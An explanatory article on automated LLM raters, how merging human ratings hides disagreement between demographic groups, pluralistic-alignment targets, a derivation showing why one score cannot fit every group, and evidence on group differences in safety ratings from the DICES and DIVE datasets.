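# Training automated raters to represent every group of human raters

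## What is an automated rater, and what does merging human ratings discard?

An LLM rater, also called an autorater or LLM judge, is a large language model (LLM) that scores content in place of a human rater. It might grade how helpful a chatbot's answer is, how offensive a comment is, or whether an image is safe to show. Developers use LLM raters because human ratings are slow and expensive to collect. Most LLM raters learn from, or are checked against, a single merged human label per item, which hides cases where one group of people saw harm and another did not. In 2025, researchers mostly from Google DeepMind proposed training raters on ratings kept separate by person and group. The proposal is part of a wider effort called pluralistic alignment, which aims for AI that reflects many differing human values or that people can steer towards them. Researchers have tried several parts of the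 proposal, but not the whole.

### How an LLM rater arrives at a score

The model receives a prompt containing the item, instructions and a scale. The instructions specify the quality to judge and whether to score one item or choose between two. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reprints a well-known prompt of the second kind, with instructions to act as an impartial judge of two chatbot answers, explain the judgment briefly, ignore the answers' length and order, and finish with a fixed code for "A", "B" or a tie.

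The model then does what it does with any text. For every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next, it computes a number called a logit, and the logits convert into probabilities. Software can get a score out of this in two ways. It can let the model write its answer and pick the number out of the text. Or it can look at the point where the number would appear and read off the probability of each point on the scale. Lyu, Do and Pergola (2026), in *Human-Residual Steering*, write the second method as

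$$P_J(k \mid x) = \frac{\exp z_k(x)}{\sum_{j} \exp z_j(x)}$$

where *x* is the item with its criterion, *z<sub>k</sub>* is the logit of the token for rating *k*, and the sum runs over the valid ratings only.

Suppose an automated rater gives the ratings 1 to 5 probabilities of 0.05, 0.45, 0.10, 0.35 and 0.05. Software that takes the most likely token records a 2, but the probability-weighted average is 2.9. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, found the average more accurate than the most likely score in 92 of 120 comparisons, on benchmarks where people had marked the better of two responses. Ties cause much of the problem with using the most likely score. On one benchmark, a small Llama model gave both responses the same most likely score 35% of the time, and the average still identified the better response in 69% of those cases.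 Asking for written reasoning before the score also tended to concentrate the probability on one rating.

Those probabilities describe the model's uncertainty about its own next token. They don't forecast how people would vote, at least not without further training. *Judging with Confidence* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) points out that probabilities extracted afterwards from a rater built to give single verdicts will not in general match the split in a human population.

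### Where the scores go

Some scores only measure a model's performance, while others are used to choose which data to keep. *DKL* (2026), a paper on teaching language models new knowledge, used a Llama model to rate question-and-answer pairs from 1 to 10, and only pairs with a 10 were kept. One set shrank from 2,269 pairs to 1,554. The filter removed about 71% of the pairs that people had marked as ill-formed. *DKL* also used another Llama model to grade answers, and checked that grader against the majority label from human annotators.

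Scores have a more lasting effect when they are used as rewards. In reinforcement learning, a model writes responses, a rater scores them, and the training algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring responses more likely. Some algorithms use only the differences in score between responses to the same query. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) gives the example of eight responses, six of which score 0.8, one 0.6 and one 0. Fifteen of the 28 possible pairs are ties, so the scores give the algorithm no basis for favoring any of the top six over the others. If the rater has learned only the majority's sense of what is offensive, training pushes the new model towards that sense too.

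The scorer in this loop is often a reward model, which is a model that developers train on human judgments in order to use its scores to train another model. The usual recipe starts from a language model and adds a small layer that turns its internal state at the end of a response into one number, *r*. People compare pairs of responses, and training fits the numbers to their choices:

$$P(\text{A preferred to B}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

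Two options with equal rewards each have a 0.5 probability of being chosen, and an option whose reward is higher by 2 has a probability of about 0.88. Training lowers the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to each choice that people made. Since only the gap between rewards affects the probability, a reward of 3.1 means nothing by itself, unlike a rating of "4 out of 5".

A prompted judge needs no such training. Its standard is written in the prompt, where anyone can read and edit it, while a reward model's standard is encoded in parameters fitted to thousands of comparisons. The prompt can also name a group of people whose view the judge should take. A conventional reward model has no obvious place to name a group, because it takes a query and a response and outputs one number. The two types now overlap, though. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) describes "generative" reward models,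 which learn to write a critique before giving a score.

Whatever the design, developers usually judge the rater by how well it agrees with people. In *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025) doubt that this check is as sound as it seems, because the human judgments behind it are often unreliable. They looked at three papers that tested LLM raters on the same benchmark of news summaries. In one, the rater was given no definition of "fluency", and in another, the researchers wrote their own.

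### Five people, one item

The human side of the comparison has an earlier problem, because several people's ratings are usually merged into one label before they reach any model. Majority vote is the most common method. *Unifying Data Perspectivism and Personalization* (2022) also mentions averaging, and adjudication, where someone settles the disputed items. These methods are reasonable when the question has a factual answer. If four people see a bird in a photograph and a fifth doesn't, the fifth probably made a mistake.

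Some questions don't have that kind of answer. For example, suppose five people rate how offensive a comment is, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (extremely), and they answer 2, 2, 2, 4 and 4.

The majority label, the one most raters chose, is 2. It would also be 2 if all five people had answered 2, or if they had answered 2, 2, 2, 5, 5. The label doesn't record that two of the five found the comment quite offensive.

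The mean is 2.8, which at least changes when the minority's ratings change. But nobody on the panel rated the comment 2.8, or even 3, and a panel that answered 3, 3, 3, 3, 2 would have the same mean despite being almost unanimous.

The rating distribution, also known as a soft label, is the share of raters who chose each point on the scale. Here it is 0%, 60%, 0%, 40%, 0%. Anyone who has the distribution can work out the majority label and the mean from it, whereas neither of those is enough to rebuild the distribution. So it is clearly the better thing to keep. It still drops something, which shows up once the five people belong to groups. Here are two ways the same ratings could have come about:

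| Rater | Rating | Group in case A | Group in case B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | older | older |
| 2 | 2 | older | older |
| 3 | 2 | older | younger |
| 4 | 4 | younger | older |
| 5 | 4 | younger | younger |

Both cases have three older raters, two younger ones and the same rating distribution. In case A the age groups disagree completely: every older rater chose 2 and every younger rater chose 4. In case B each group is split internally, and age explains little. A model that learns only the pooled 60/40 split has no way to tell these situations apart. (With two or three people per group, neither does anyone else, really. A real study needs many more raters before it can call such a pattern a group difference.)

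Case A also shows that the merged label depends on who is on the panel. If the panel had three younger and two older people with the same opinions, the ratings would be 4, 4, 4, 2, 2. The majority label would rise to 4 and the mean to 3.2. A platform that removes comments averaging above 3 would keep the comment with the original panel and remove it with this one. Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025) note in *Whose View of Safety?* that real safety evaluations often use panels this small, with only three to five ratings per item averaged into one verdict of safe or unsafe.

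Disaggregated ratings preserve the difference between the cases. Each row holds one person's rating of one item, with some record of who gave it, such as a rater number, the person's age and gender, or both. From these rows one can compute separate group distributions for older and younger raters, or check whether rater 4 is harsh about everything. Every merged summary can still be computed from the rows later, although storing them raises privacy questions.

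In one dataset, merging ratings hid disagreement about nearly every comment. *Calibrate, Don't Retrain* (Bisharat, Skees and colleagues, 2026) studied 9,553 Instagram comments, each graded by five annotators for the severity of cyberbullying. All five agreed on only 4.1% of the comments. Another 28.6% were three-to-two splits, and for 20.4% no severity level got more than two votes, so most annotators had not chosen the "majority" label. The dataset overrepresents contested comments, because it includes only those that at least three annotators considered cyberbullying. It leaves out about 95,000 others from the same threads, most of which annotators more easily agreed were harmless.

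### From noise to information

*Truth Is a Lie* (Aroyo and Welty, 2015) argued that when annotators split like this, "disagreement is not noise but signal". The standard view had long been that such splits were a defect in the data, caused by unclear instructions or by annotators who needed more training. The paper described this view as a set of myths, among them that every example has one correct interpretation and that disagreement is bad. Its evidence came from medical text, where workers had to say how two terms in a sentence were related. When a sentence linked a type of contrast agent to a disease in patients with kidney failure, some workers chose "cause" and others "side effect", and both readings are defensible. Workers did not disagree about a plainer sentence on antibiotics as a treatment for typhus.

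Aroyo and Welty treated disagreement mostly as a sign of a vague sentence or a badly drawn category, and sometimes of a careless worker. They hardly considered disagreement between groups of people with different outlooks. Their quality check labeled a worker as low quality if that worker consistently disagreed with the crowd and with every other individual. The only member of a minority group on a panel could easily be labeled low quality for this reason.

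*On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets* (2021) analyzed eight labeling tasks from three datasets. For many of the tasks, a significant proportion of annotators had very low agreement with the majority vote, and agreement could vary considerably between demographic groups. Some of those annotators may have been careless, but carelessness alone wouldn't obviously explain the differences between groups. Most datasets at the time included only merged labels. The paper recommended that dataset developers consider publishing each annotator's labels, plus demographic information where they can do so responsibly.

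In *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, Plank (2022) proposed the term "human label variation" for plausible differences between labels, because "disagreement" suggests that two opposing labels can't both be right. Plank kept "error" for things like lapses of attention, but acknowledged that telling errors apart from real variation was still an open problem. Plank also found that most papers introducing methods for learning from variation still tested them against a single "correct" label per item.

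Practice has changed more slowly than opinion. Munir, Mah and colleagues (2026), in *The Consensus Trap*, reviewed 346 papers from 2020 to 2025 and still describe majority vote as the standard way to resolve disagreement, though they see a shift towards methods that preserve it. According to Lyu and colleagues, most work on aligning LLM raters with people also aims at average ratings or majority labels. Li and colleagues write that training on single verdicts "erases minority viewpoints by construction". *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) points out that when the only groups that consider an item harmful are outvoted, a model trained on the majority label never learns of their view.

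### The proposal and its status

The obvious remedy is to train the rater on the disaggregated ratings. Rastogi and colleagues built a suitable dataset, DIVE, which contains image-safety ratings from a demographically balanced pool of people. They prompted a language model to rate as members of each group would, but its scores matched the groups' ratings poorly. They therefore wrote that future work should look for ways to train models on the data, "to produce LLM-raters that are aligned with all humans".

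Rastogi and colleagues suggested this as future work, in one sentence at the end of a results section. They did not train such a rater, propose a method for training one, or define what being aligned with all humans would mean when humans disagree. Their raters also all came through one online recruitment platform, so they do not represent all humans. Their experiment does not prove that training is necessary, because the model they prompted was small, with 4 billion parameters, and they acknowledge that they did not test anything close to the best models available.

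Li and colleagues trained raters to predict what share of a population would prefer each of two responses, though the votes came from another language model playing randomly chosen personas. Lyu and colleagues used individual ratings from real people to correct a rater's predicted distribution. Both aimed for one distribution for everybody. This falls short because, as Bisharat and colleagues explain, a shared model that gives one distribution per comment cannot give men's and women's judgments of that comment different weight.

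## What could it mean for one rater to agree with every group?

Rastogi and colleagues' phrase "aligned with all humans" has several possible meanings, and a rater can succeed under one while failing under another. Suppose, for example, that 100 people rate how offensive a comment is, from 1 to 5. Of the 80 older people, 40 choose 1 and 40 choose 3, so their mean is 2. Of the 20 younger people, 10 choose 3 and 10 choose 5, so their mean is 4. Across all 100, 40% choose 1, 50% choose 3 and 10% choose 5.

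### Three forms of pluralism

Much of the vocabulary for this problem comes from *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024), which defines three ways a language model can be pluralistic. The definitions mostly concern answers to questions, so they need some adapting to apply to ratings.

An Overton-pluralistic model presents every reasonable answer to a question. The name comes from the Overton window, political science's term for the range of ideas the public finds acceptable at a given time. Sorensen and colleagues distinguish correct answers, which can be verified or are accepted by nearly everyone, from reasonable ones, which have inconclusive evidence behind them or the support of a significant part of the population. An Overton-pluralistic LLM rater would report every defensible rating, preferably with reasons. For example, it might rate a comment 1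 if read as teasing between friends and 5 if read as a slur. This approach suits written critiques better than numerical scores, and Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge that it needs long responses. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a way to train a single small model to respond this way.

Someone still has to decide how much support a rating needs to count as reasonable. If the threshold is 15% of all raters, the rating of 5 doesn't count, even though half of the younger people chose it.

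A steerable model gives answers that faithfully reflect whatever perspective the user specifies. One way to steer a model is demographic prompting, which tells it to rate as a member of some group would. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) also counts personalization, which steers the model to a single user's perspective. A steerable rater should give the comment a higher score for younger people than for older people, but how much higher isn't obvious. The younger people are split between 3 and 5, so a 3, a 5 or an average of 4 could each be called faithful. Sorensen and colleagues note this difficulty and warn that broadly defined attributes can reduce people to stereotypes. They think some purposes require evaluators to look at intersectional groups, which combine several attributes.

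Distributional pluralism means that the model is as likely to give each answer as some reference population is. To match the whole panel, the rater should assign probabilities of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1 to the ratings 1, 3 and 5. Reporting these probabilities is better than acting on one rating drawn at random from them, which could lead a platform to remove a comment one day and allow the same comment the next. A developer also has to choose which population the rater should match, and there is no obvious choice for a product that people use worldwide.

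Researchers usually test this form by measuring the distance between two distributions. *VITAL* (2025), a set of test questions about health, uses the Jensen-Shannon distance, which is zero when the model's distribution and the people's are identical. For steerable pluralism, *VITAL* uses accuracy, meaning how often the response keeps to the requested perspective. Sorensen and colleagues used the Jensen-Shannon distance to compare models before and after ordinary alignment training, and found that the training mostly made the match worse. For one Llama 2 model, the distance between its answers to survey questions and Americans' answers rose from 0.37 to 0.53. Those were opinion questions, so the numbers don't apply directly to ratings.

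The three forms can conflict. An Overton response always mentions the 5, while a distributional model gives a 5 only a tenth of the time. Sorensen and colleagues accept that a single model may be unable to satisfy every definition, and consider each useful for different purposes.

### Four targets for training

Before anyone can train a rater, they have to choose the quantity it should predict. Xu and Jurgens (2026), in *Beyond Consensus*, sorted methods for learning from disagreement partly by this choice. Their review covers more than 110 works, and they see a gradual movement from predicting one consensus label towards predicting individuals, groups and whole distributions. If we leave out the consensus label and separate a group's mean from its distribution, there are four targets to consider:

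| Target | Perfect output for the example comment | What the output leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled rating distribution | 40% for 1, 50% for 3, 10% for 5 | That older and younger people differ |
| Each group's mean | 2 for older people, 4 for younger people | That nobody chose 2 or 4 |
| Each group's distribution | Older: half 1, half 3. Younger: half 3, half 5 | Which older people chose 1 and which chose 3 |
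| Each individual's rating | One rating for each of the 100 people | What anyone outside the panel would say |

A rater can match the pooled distribution perfectly and still be badly wrong about a group. The pooled distribution has a mean of 2.4, which is off by 1.6 points for younger people, and it puts 40% of the probability on a rating that none of them gave.

A group's mean rating, like a whole panel's, can hide disagreement. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025), which describes a competition on learning from disagreement, gives a real example. Four annotators rated whether two questions meant the same thing, on a scale from −5 to 5. One question asked whether you have seen an alien craft, and the other asked whether you have ever seen an alien. The annotators answered −3, −1, 4 and 5. Their mean is 1.25, a weak yes that represents none of them.

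This problem doesn't arise with yes-or-no ratings. If 70% of a group call a comment toxic, the mean is 0.7 and the distribution is 70/30, which is the same information. Matching the mean differs from matching the distribution only when the scale has three or more points. *From Fallback to Frontline* (Amin, Tian and colleagues, 2026) defines its target as the average judgment of a randomly chosen member of the group, and calls the full distribution within a group a more difficult target. Under this definition, even a group member's honest rating is an imperfect estimate of the target. In the example, every older person's rating is a full point away from the older group's mean. A model can therefore be more accurate than a group's own members at predicting the group's average, even if it can't predict which members hold which views.

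Predicting individuals looks like the most ambitious target, and there is a good argument for it. *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues, 2025), which represents each rater by a short written description of their values, points out that predictions for individuals can be combined into a distribution for any group or population. The reverse doesn't work, because a group's distribution doesn't show who chose what.

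We have to combine the predictions for individuals as probabilities, though. Suppose 60% of a group choose 1, 40% choose 3, and nothing in the data tells these people apart. The best single prediction for each of them is 1, so tallying those predictions would give a group that unanimously chose 1. We get the correct split if we instead give each person a 0.6 probability of choosing 1 and a 0.4 probability of choosing 3, then average those probabilities across the group.

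The competition scored distributions and individual ratings separately, and some systems did much better on one than on the other. Part of the data came from short online exchanges in nine languages, where people had marked whether a reply was ironic. One team's system predicted the split between "ironic" and "not ironic" better than a simple baseline did, with an average distance of 0.466 against the baseline's 0.518. But on individual ratings its error rate was 41%, higher than the 32% from always predicting the most common label. The three best systems overall predicted individual ratings first and derived the distributions from them. But every rater in the test data had also appeared in the training data, so the competition didn't test this approach on new raters.

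Even within a single target, improving accuracy on some items can reduce it on others. In *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026), a study of sexism detection in Arabic, training on rating distributions brought predictions closer to the annotators' ratings on contested comments but further from them on unanimous ones. The trained models also marked more comments as contested than the annotators did.

### Why one score cannot fit every group

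Many uses of LLM raters need one number. It is possible to calculate exactly how much that costs. Let *s* be the score, *m<sub>g</sub>* the mean rating in group *g*, and *w<sub>g</sub>* the weight given to that group, with the weights summing to 1. The weights might be population shares, or they might count every group equally. The weighted squared error is

$$E(s) = \sum_g w_g (s - m_g)^2$$

Now let *m* be the weighted mean of the group means, and write each difference *s* − *m<sub>g</sub>* as (*s* − *m*) + (*m* − *m<sub>g</sub>*). Squaring and summing gives three terms:

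$$E(s) = (s - m)^2 + 2(s - m)\sum_g w_g (m - m_g) + \sum_g w_g (m - m_g)^2$$

The middle term is zero, because weighted differences from a weighted mean always cancel out. What remains is

$$E(s) = (s - m)^2 + \sum_g w_g (m_g - m)^2$$

The second term is the between-group variance. It doesn't contain *s*, so changing the rater can't change it. Better training, more data or a larger model can only shrink the first term, which reaches zero when *s* equals *m*.

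In the example, the weights are 0.8 and 0.2 and the means are 2 and 4. The weighted mean is 2.4, and the between-group variance is 0.8 × 0.16 + 0.2 × 2.56 = 0.64. Here is what happens at three possible scores:

| Score | Squared error for older people | Squared error for younger people | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 4 | 0.80 |
| 2.4 | 0.16 | 2.56 | 0.64 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |

A score of 2 is perfect for four fifths of the people and very poor for the rest. A score of 2.4 gives the lowest total squared error, but still leaves younger people with 16 times the squared error of older people. A score of 3 serves the groups equally well, but the total is more than 50% higher than at 2.4.

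Changing the error measure or the group weights changes the best score, but no single score can equal both 2 and 4. If we use plain distance instead of squared distance, the best score is 2, and younger people's ratings have no effect on it. If we keep squared error but weight the two groups equally, the best score is 3 and the between-group variance rises to 1.

The same limit applies if the rater outputs a whole distribution but gives the same one for everybody. A group's share of 1s is the mean you get by counting each person who chose 1 as one and everyone else as zero, so the derivation applies separately to each point on the scale. Half of the older people and none of the younger people chose 1, so any single figure for the share of 1s must be wrong for at least one group.

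Separate scores for older and younger people remove the between-group term but not the disagreement within each group. If we measure error against the 100 individual ratings, the total also includes the within-group variance, which is 1 here because everyone is one point away from their group's mean. Only predictions for individuals can reduce that term, and probably not to zero. Xu and Jurgens cite research in which annotators gave inconsistent responses about a quarter of the time across four language tasks.

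The limit also varies from item to item. When all groups have the same mean on an item, the between-group variance is zero and one score can match every group's mean. This can happen even when the groups disagree, for example if everyone in one group chose 3 while the other group split evenly between 1 and 5. That is a good reason to compare whole distributions instead of averages, as Sorensen and colleagues advise.

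Reward models have a similar limit. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, showed that fitting one reward model to comparisons from several groups amounts to fitting the weighted average of the groups' preferences. They also proved a lower bound on how far the single model must be from the one that would suit group *u*:

$$\lVert \phi^* - \phi_u^* \rVert \geq \frac{\epsilon\,(1 - \eta(u))}{4D}$$

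The left side is the distance between the two models' parameters. On the right, *ε* measures how distinctive the group's preferences are, *η(u)* is the group's weight, and *D* is a limit on the size of the numbers that describe each response. The guaranteed mismatch grows as the group becomes more distinctive or its weight shrinks, so it is worst for small groups with unusual views. In one experiment, the majority preferred text with positive sentiment and a minority preferred concise text. A language model trained on the single reward wrote very positive text and ignored the preference for conciseness.

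A rater with several outputs can match divided opinion more closely than a rater with one. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) replaces the single reward function with a small set of them. If 70% of people prefer one response to another, about 70% of the functions should too. These sets matched the splits in people's preferences more closely than the best possible single reward function could, without requiring people to be assigned to groups in advance.

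When groups' means differ, a rater can be "aligned with all" in only two ways. It can give several outputs, such as a score or distribution for each group, or it can give one score that is openly a compromise. Philosophers and economists have proposed rules for choosing a compromise, including averaging and protecting whoever fares worst. More data doesn't settle which rule to use. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) calls it theoretically impossible to merge diverse preferences into one reward "without imposing value choices". A developer who trains on the majority label or the pooled mean has also made such a choice, perhaps without noticing.

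### Ratings that should follow a rule or a fact

An obvious objection is that some ratings shouldn't depend on opinion. Whether a photograph shows a bird is a question of fact, and moderators are supposed to apply a platform's written policy on hate speech whatever they personally find hateful. It wouldn't make sense in either case to train a rater to reproduce each group's view.

The objection is right about those ratings, and *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) offers a way to identify them. In descriptive annotation, people give their own views, and the results work like a very detailed survey. In prescriptive annotation, people apply one view written down in guidelines, whether or not they share it. A researcher who studies beliefs about hate speech needs descriptive data, while an engineer who builds a moderation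 system for a social media company may need prescriptive data. Röttger and colleagues don't consider either approach better in general, but they think dataset creators should choose one deliberately.

One experiment compared asking annotators for their personal views with asking them to apply a shared standard. Sixty annotators, split at random into three groups of 20, labeled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. One group answered the question "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" Another received detailed guidelines and judged whether each post met the criteria for hate speech. A control group answered the same question about criteria with only a short definition. Agreement was measured with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance. Kappa was 0.20 in the group giving personal views, 0.78 in the group with detailed guidelines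 and 0.15 in the control group. Asking about criteria and giving a short definition evidently wasn't enough to make people apply a shared standard.

Training a rater can't reduce the between-group variance behind the limit derived above, but asking people a different question might. If older and younger people apply the same detailed rule, their mean ratings should move closer together. This is an inference from the experiment, which measured overall agreement and didn't compare demographic groups. However, the new ratings would no longer measure how offensive younger people find the comment.

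Opinion also returns when someone writes the rule. Röttger and colleagues warn that deciding which belief to encode can disregard minority views if marginalized people have no part in the process. The advantage of written guidelines is that anyone can read them and object.

Guidelines never cover everything, so Röttger and colleagues recommend a diverse group of annotators even for prescriptive work. *Can LLM Annotators Match Human Consistency?* (2026) tested its guidelines on about 50 samples and revised them before five people labeled each item. All five gave different labels only about 1% of the time, but they still disagreed on boundary cases. If one group keeps applying a rule differently from the others, ratings broken down by group will show it, and the remedy is to correct the labels or rewrite the rule.

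A rater that enforces a rule should learn from people's judgments of whether something breaks the rule, even when the rule seems to consist entirely of facts. *Judging facts, judging norms* (Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues, 2023) compared such judgments with a method that collects only facts and lets software apply the rule. It used made-up rules about clothing, school meals, pets and online comments. Some participants said only whether certain features were present, such as a high sugar content in a meal, and software counted any such feature as a violation. Others saw the rule and judged directly whether the item broke it. For each rule, 20 people in each condition judged 2,000 items. People who judged violations directly found fewer of them, by as much as 15 to 20 percentage points on average for meals and pets. Models trained on the factual labels also reported more violations than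 human judges did.

Some tasks are easy to classify. Checking a sum or a date is a matter of fact, and deciding whether a post breaks a platform's policy is prescriptive. Asking how offensive a person finds a joke, or which of two poems they prefer, is descriptive. For questions like these, it makes sense to want a rater that represents every group.

Many of the tasks that developers give to LLM raters are harder to classify. Hate speech detection is the standard example. Röttger and colleagues call it highly subjective, while *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) lists it, along with detecting the stance a text takes, among subjective tasks that people annotate by guideline. Chehbouni and colleagues worry about using LLM raters for hate speech at all, because the models tend to agree with each other more than people do, which may hide informative disagreement.

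Raters can disagree even about technical quality. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) examines ratings of commit messages, the short notes in which programmers explain a change to their code. Six people rated 400 messages from 0 to 4 on how well they described the change. All six gave the same rating for only 8.5% of the messages, and for nearly half, the ratings were at least two points apart. The paper uses the term "ground-truth illusion" for treating a merged label as the one correct answer in such cases. Some of the disagreement may come from vague criteria, which better guidelines could fix, and some from programmers wanting different things from a commit message. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) allows for both causes, and finds that when an item can have several correct ratings, the way people are asked to rate it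 affects which LLM rater looks best.

Safety is the most important disputed case. A company may have a detailed policy on which images its model can produce, and people may still differ over which images they find harmful. A developer may reasonably want to know both whether an image breaks the policy and how harmful people in each group find it, and can ask these questions separately. But if the developer simply asks whether an image is "safe", annotators have to work out which question was meant. Röttger and colleagues think most datasets of their time had this flaw, so that the labels neither recorded the range of people's beliefs nor consistently reflected any one of them.

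## How much do groups of people differ in their ratings?

Groups differ a little on average, and people within the same group differ much more. The best evidence on safety ratings comes from two datasets, DICES and DIVE. Researchers, mostly at Google, created both by collecting dozens of ratings for each item and recording each rater's age, gender and ethnicity.

### DICES: conversations with a chatbot

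*DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) draws two samples from about 8,000 conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into saying something unsafe. DICES-990 has 990 conversations with 60 to 70 ratings each, from 173 people in the US and India who each rated part of the set. DICES-350 has 350 conversations, and 123 people in the US rated every one of them. For DICES-350, the researchers aimed for equal numbers of raters from 12 groups, one for each combination of three age groups and four ethnic groups.

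Raters answered questions about possible problems in the chatbot's last reply, such as whether it incited hatred or repeated false theories. DICES-350 had 16 of these questions, and a single "yes" made the rater's overall rating "unsafe". About 60% of the overall ratings were safe, 33% unsafe and 6% unsure. A safety expert also labeled each of the 350 conversations, and five more experts checked the label. The expert label differed from the crowd's majority label in 34% of conversations. In most of these (30% of all conversations), the expert chose unsafe and the crowd chose safe.

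Later papers give different numbers of raters for DICES because they filter the data differently. Aroyo and colleagues removed 19 of the 123 raters from DICES-350, leaving 104, for reasons such as working suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* uses all 123. Aroyo and colleagues also removed 13 of the 173 raters from DICES-990. *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment* (Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo, 2026) kept only 119, partly because it excluded people who had not given a specific ethnicity. Filtering can also change the balance between groups. The 19 raters removed from DICES-350 included 14 of the 61 men but only 5 of the 62 women.

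### DIVE: images that people were likely to dispute

DIVE, the dataset on which Rastogi and colleagues tried demographic prompting, has 1,000 pairs, each made up of a prompt and the image that a text-to-image model made from it. The pairs come from Adversarial Nibbler, a public challenge to find harmless-looking prompts that produce harmful images. Of the pairs, 450 are about bias, 300 are sexually explicit and 250 are violent.

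Rastogi and colleagues deliberately chose disputed items. Each pair in the source collection already had six judgments, one from the participant who submitted it and by definition considered it unsafe, and five from "policy raters" trained in safety guidelines. For each combination of harm and topic, they first took pairs with three "unsafe" judgments, then those with two, four, one, five and finally six, usually stopping at 50 pairs.

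| "Unsafe" judgments out of six | Share of source collection | Share of DIVE |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34% | 37% |
| 2 to 4 | 17% | 53% |
| 5 or 6 | 50% | 11% |

So DIVE's figures on disagreement describe difficult images, and people would presumably agree more about the ordinary output of an image model.

The main analyses use 637 raters who passed quality checks. They belong to 30 intersectional groups of nearly equal size, covering two genders, three generations and five ethnicities. Each person rated about 50 pairs, so each pair has about 32 ratings, or roughly one from each group. Raters scored from 0 to 4 how harmful they found the image and how harmful they thought other people would find it. All lived in the US or UK and had opted in to studies with harmful content. The ethnic categories are broad. "East Asian", for instance, includes people from the Middle East.

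### Average differences are small

Here are the mean ratings for some of the groups in DIVE:

| Group | Harm to self | Harm to others |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 0.85 | 1.24 |
| Women | 1.08 | 1.33 |
| White raters | 0.77 | 1.15 |
| Black raters | 1.20 | 1.35 |
| GenX (44 and over) | 0.96 | 1.27 |
| GenZ (18 to 27) | 0.97 | 1.28 |

Rastogi and colleagues also compared individual ratings by women and men of the same generation and ethnicity, for images on the same topic. They put the probability that the woman gives the higher harm-to-self score at 0.55. This statistic, from the Mann-Whitney test, conventionally counts a tie as half, so 0.5 means no difference. For example, the result would be 0.55 if the woman's score were higher 30% of the time, the man's were higher 20% of the time, and the two were equal the other 50%.

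The figure is 0.57 for a Black rater against a White rater, the largest gap between any two ethnic groups. It is 0.503 for GenZ against GenX, and no two generations differ more. The differences shrink when people rate harm to others, with figures of 0.52 for gender, 0.53 for Black and White raters, and 0.502 for GenZ and GenX.

All of these differences are statistically significant, including 0.503, but with almost 32,000 ratings, even a difference too small to matter can be significant. Knowing that someone is a woman barely helps you guess how she rated a particular image, and knowing her generation helps even less.

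The size of the gaps probably also depends on who appears in the images. *Just a strange pic* (2025), a study of how diverse annotators judge the safety of generated images, suggests that women and non-White annotators may have given higher harm scores because they were more sensitive to the kinds of images that more often showed people like them. DIVE's prompts mention women and girls nearly twice as often as men and boys, and mention Black people disproportionately often. If most of the images insulted old White men instead, the groups might rank differently by harm score.

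People don't always see more harm than outsiders do in content that targets their own group. *ModelCitizens* (2025) found that outsiders rated toxic content about Asian people as less toxic than Asian annotators did, but rated content about Black people, LGBTQ+ people and women as more toxic than annotators from those groups did. *Are we chasing ghosts?* (2026) tested whether raters' backgrounds could partly explain toxicity ratings that split people into opposing camps, and found that ethnicity was a systematic source of these splits. For some attributes, such as the importance of religion, the split tended to be larger the further apart the groups were.

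### Most disagreement is within groups

Overall reliability in DIVE is 0.24. This is a measure of agreement called Krippendorff's alpha:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

*D<sub>o</sub>* is the average disagreement between people who rated the same item, and *D<sub>e</sub>* is the disagreement expected if the ratings were shuffled across items. Like Fleiss' kappa, alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. An alpha of 0.24 means that two people rating the same image disagree 76% as much as they would if their ratings had nothing to do with the image.

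Reliability is mostly not much higher within a single demographic group than among all raters. It is 0.25 among women, 0.24 among men, 0.27 among White raters and 0.26 among Black raters. If demographic groups explained this disagreement, reliability within each group should be much higher.

The group association index compares the two kinds of agreement directly:

$$\text{GAI} = \frac{\text{agreement within the group}}{\text{agreement between the group and everyone else}}$$

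An index above 1 means that members agree with each other more than they agree with outsiders. Rastogi and colleagues calculated it from the higher of each rater's two harm scores, for single attributes and for pairs of attributes:

| Group | Agreement within group | Agreement with others | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| All Black raters | 0.26 | 0.23 | 1.12 |
| Black GenX | 0.24 | 0.23 | 1.06 |
| Black Millennials | 0.31 | 0.24 | 1.29 |
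| Black GenZ | 0.33 | 0.24 | 1.38 |
| White GenZ | 0.30 | 0.25 | 1.19 |
| East Asian GenX | 0.19 | 0.23 | 0.83 |

Only three of the 41 groups had an index that remained statistically significant after correction for the number of tests: Black raters as a whole, Black Millennials and Black GenZ. Black raters as a whole have a high index because their agreement with other people is low. They agree among themselves about as much as White or South Asian raters do. The younger Black groups do agree more among themselves, which is a good argument for recording intersectional groups, because neither "Black" nor "GenZ" alone would have revealed it. South Asian women (1.15) and White women (1.14) also had fairly high indexes, but these weren't significant after the correction. No combination of gender and age stood out.

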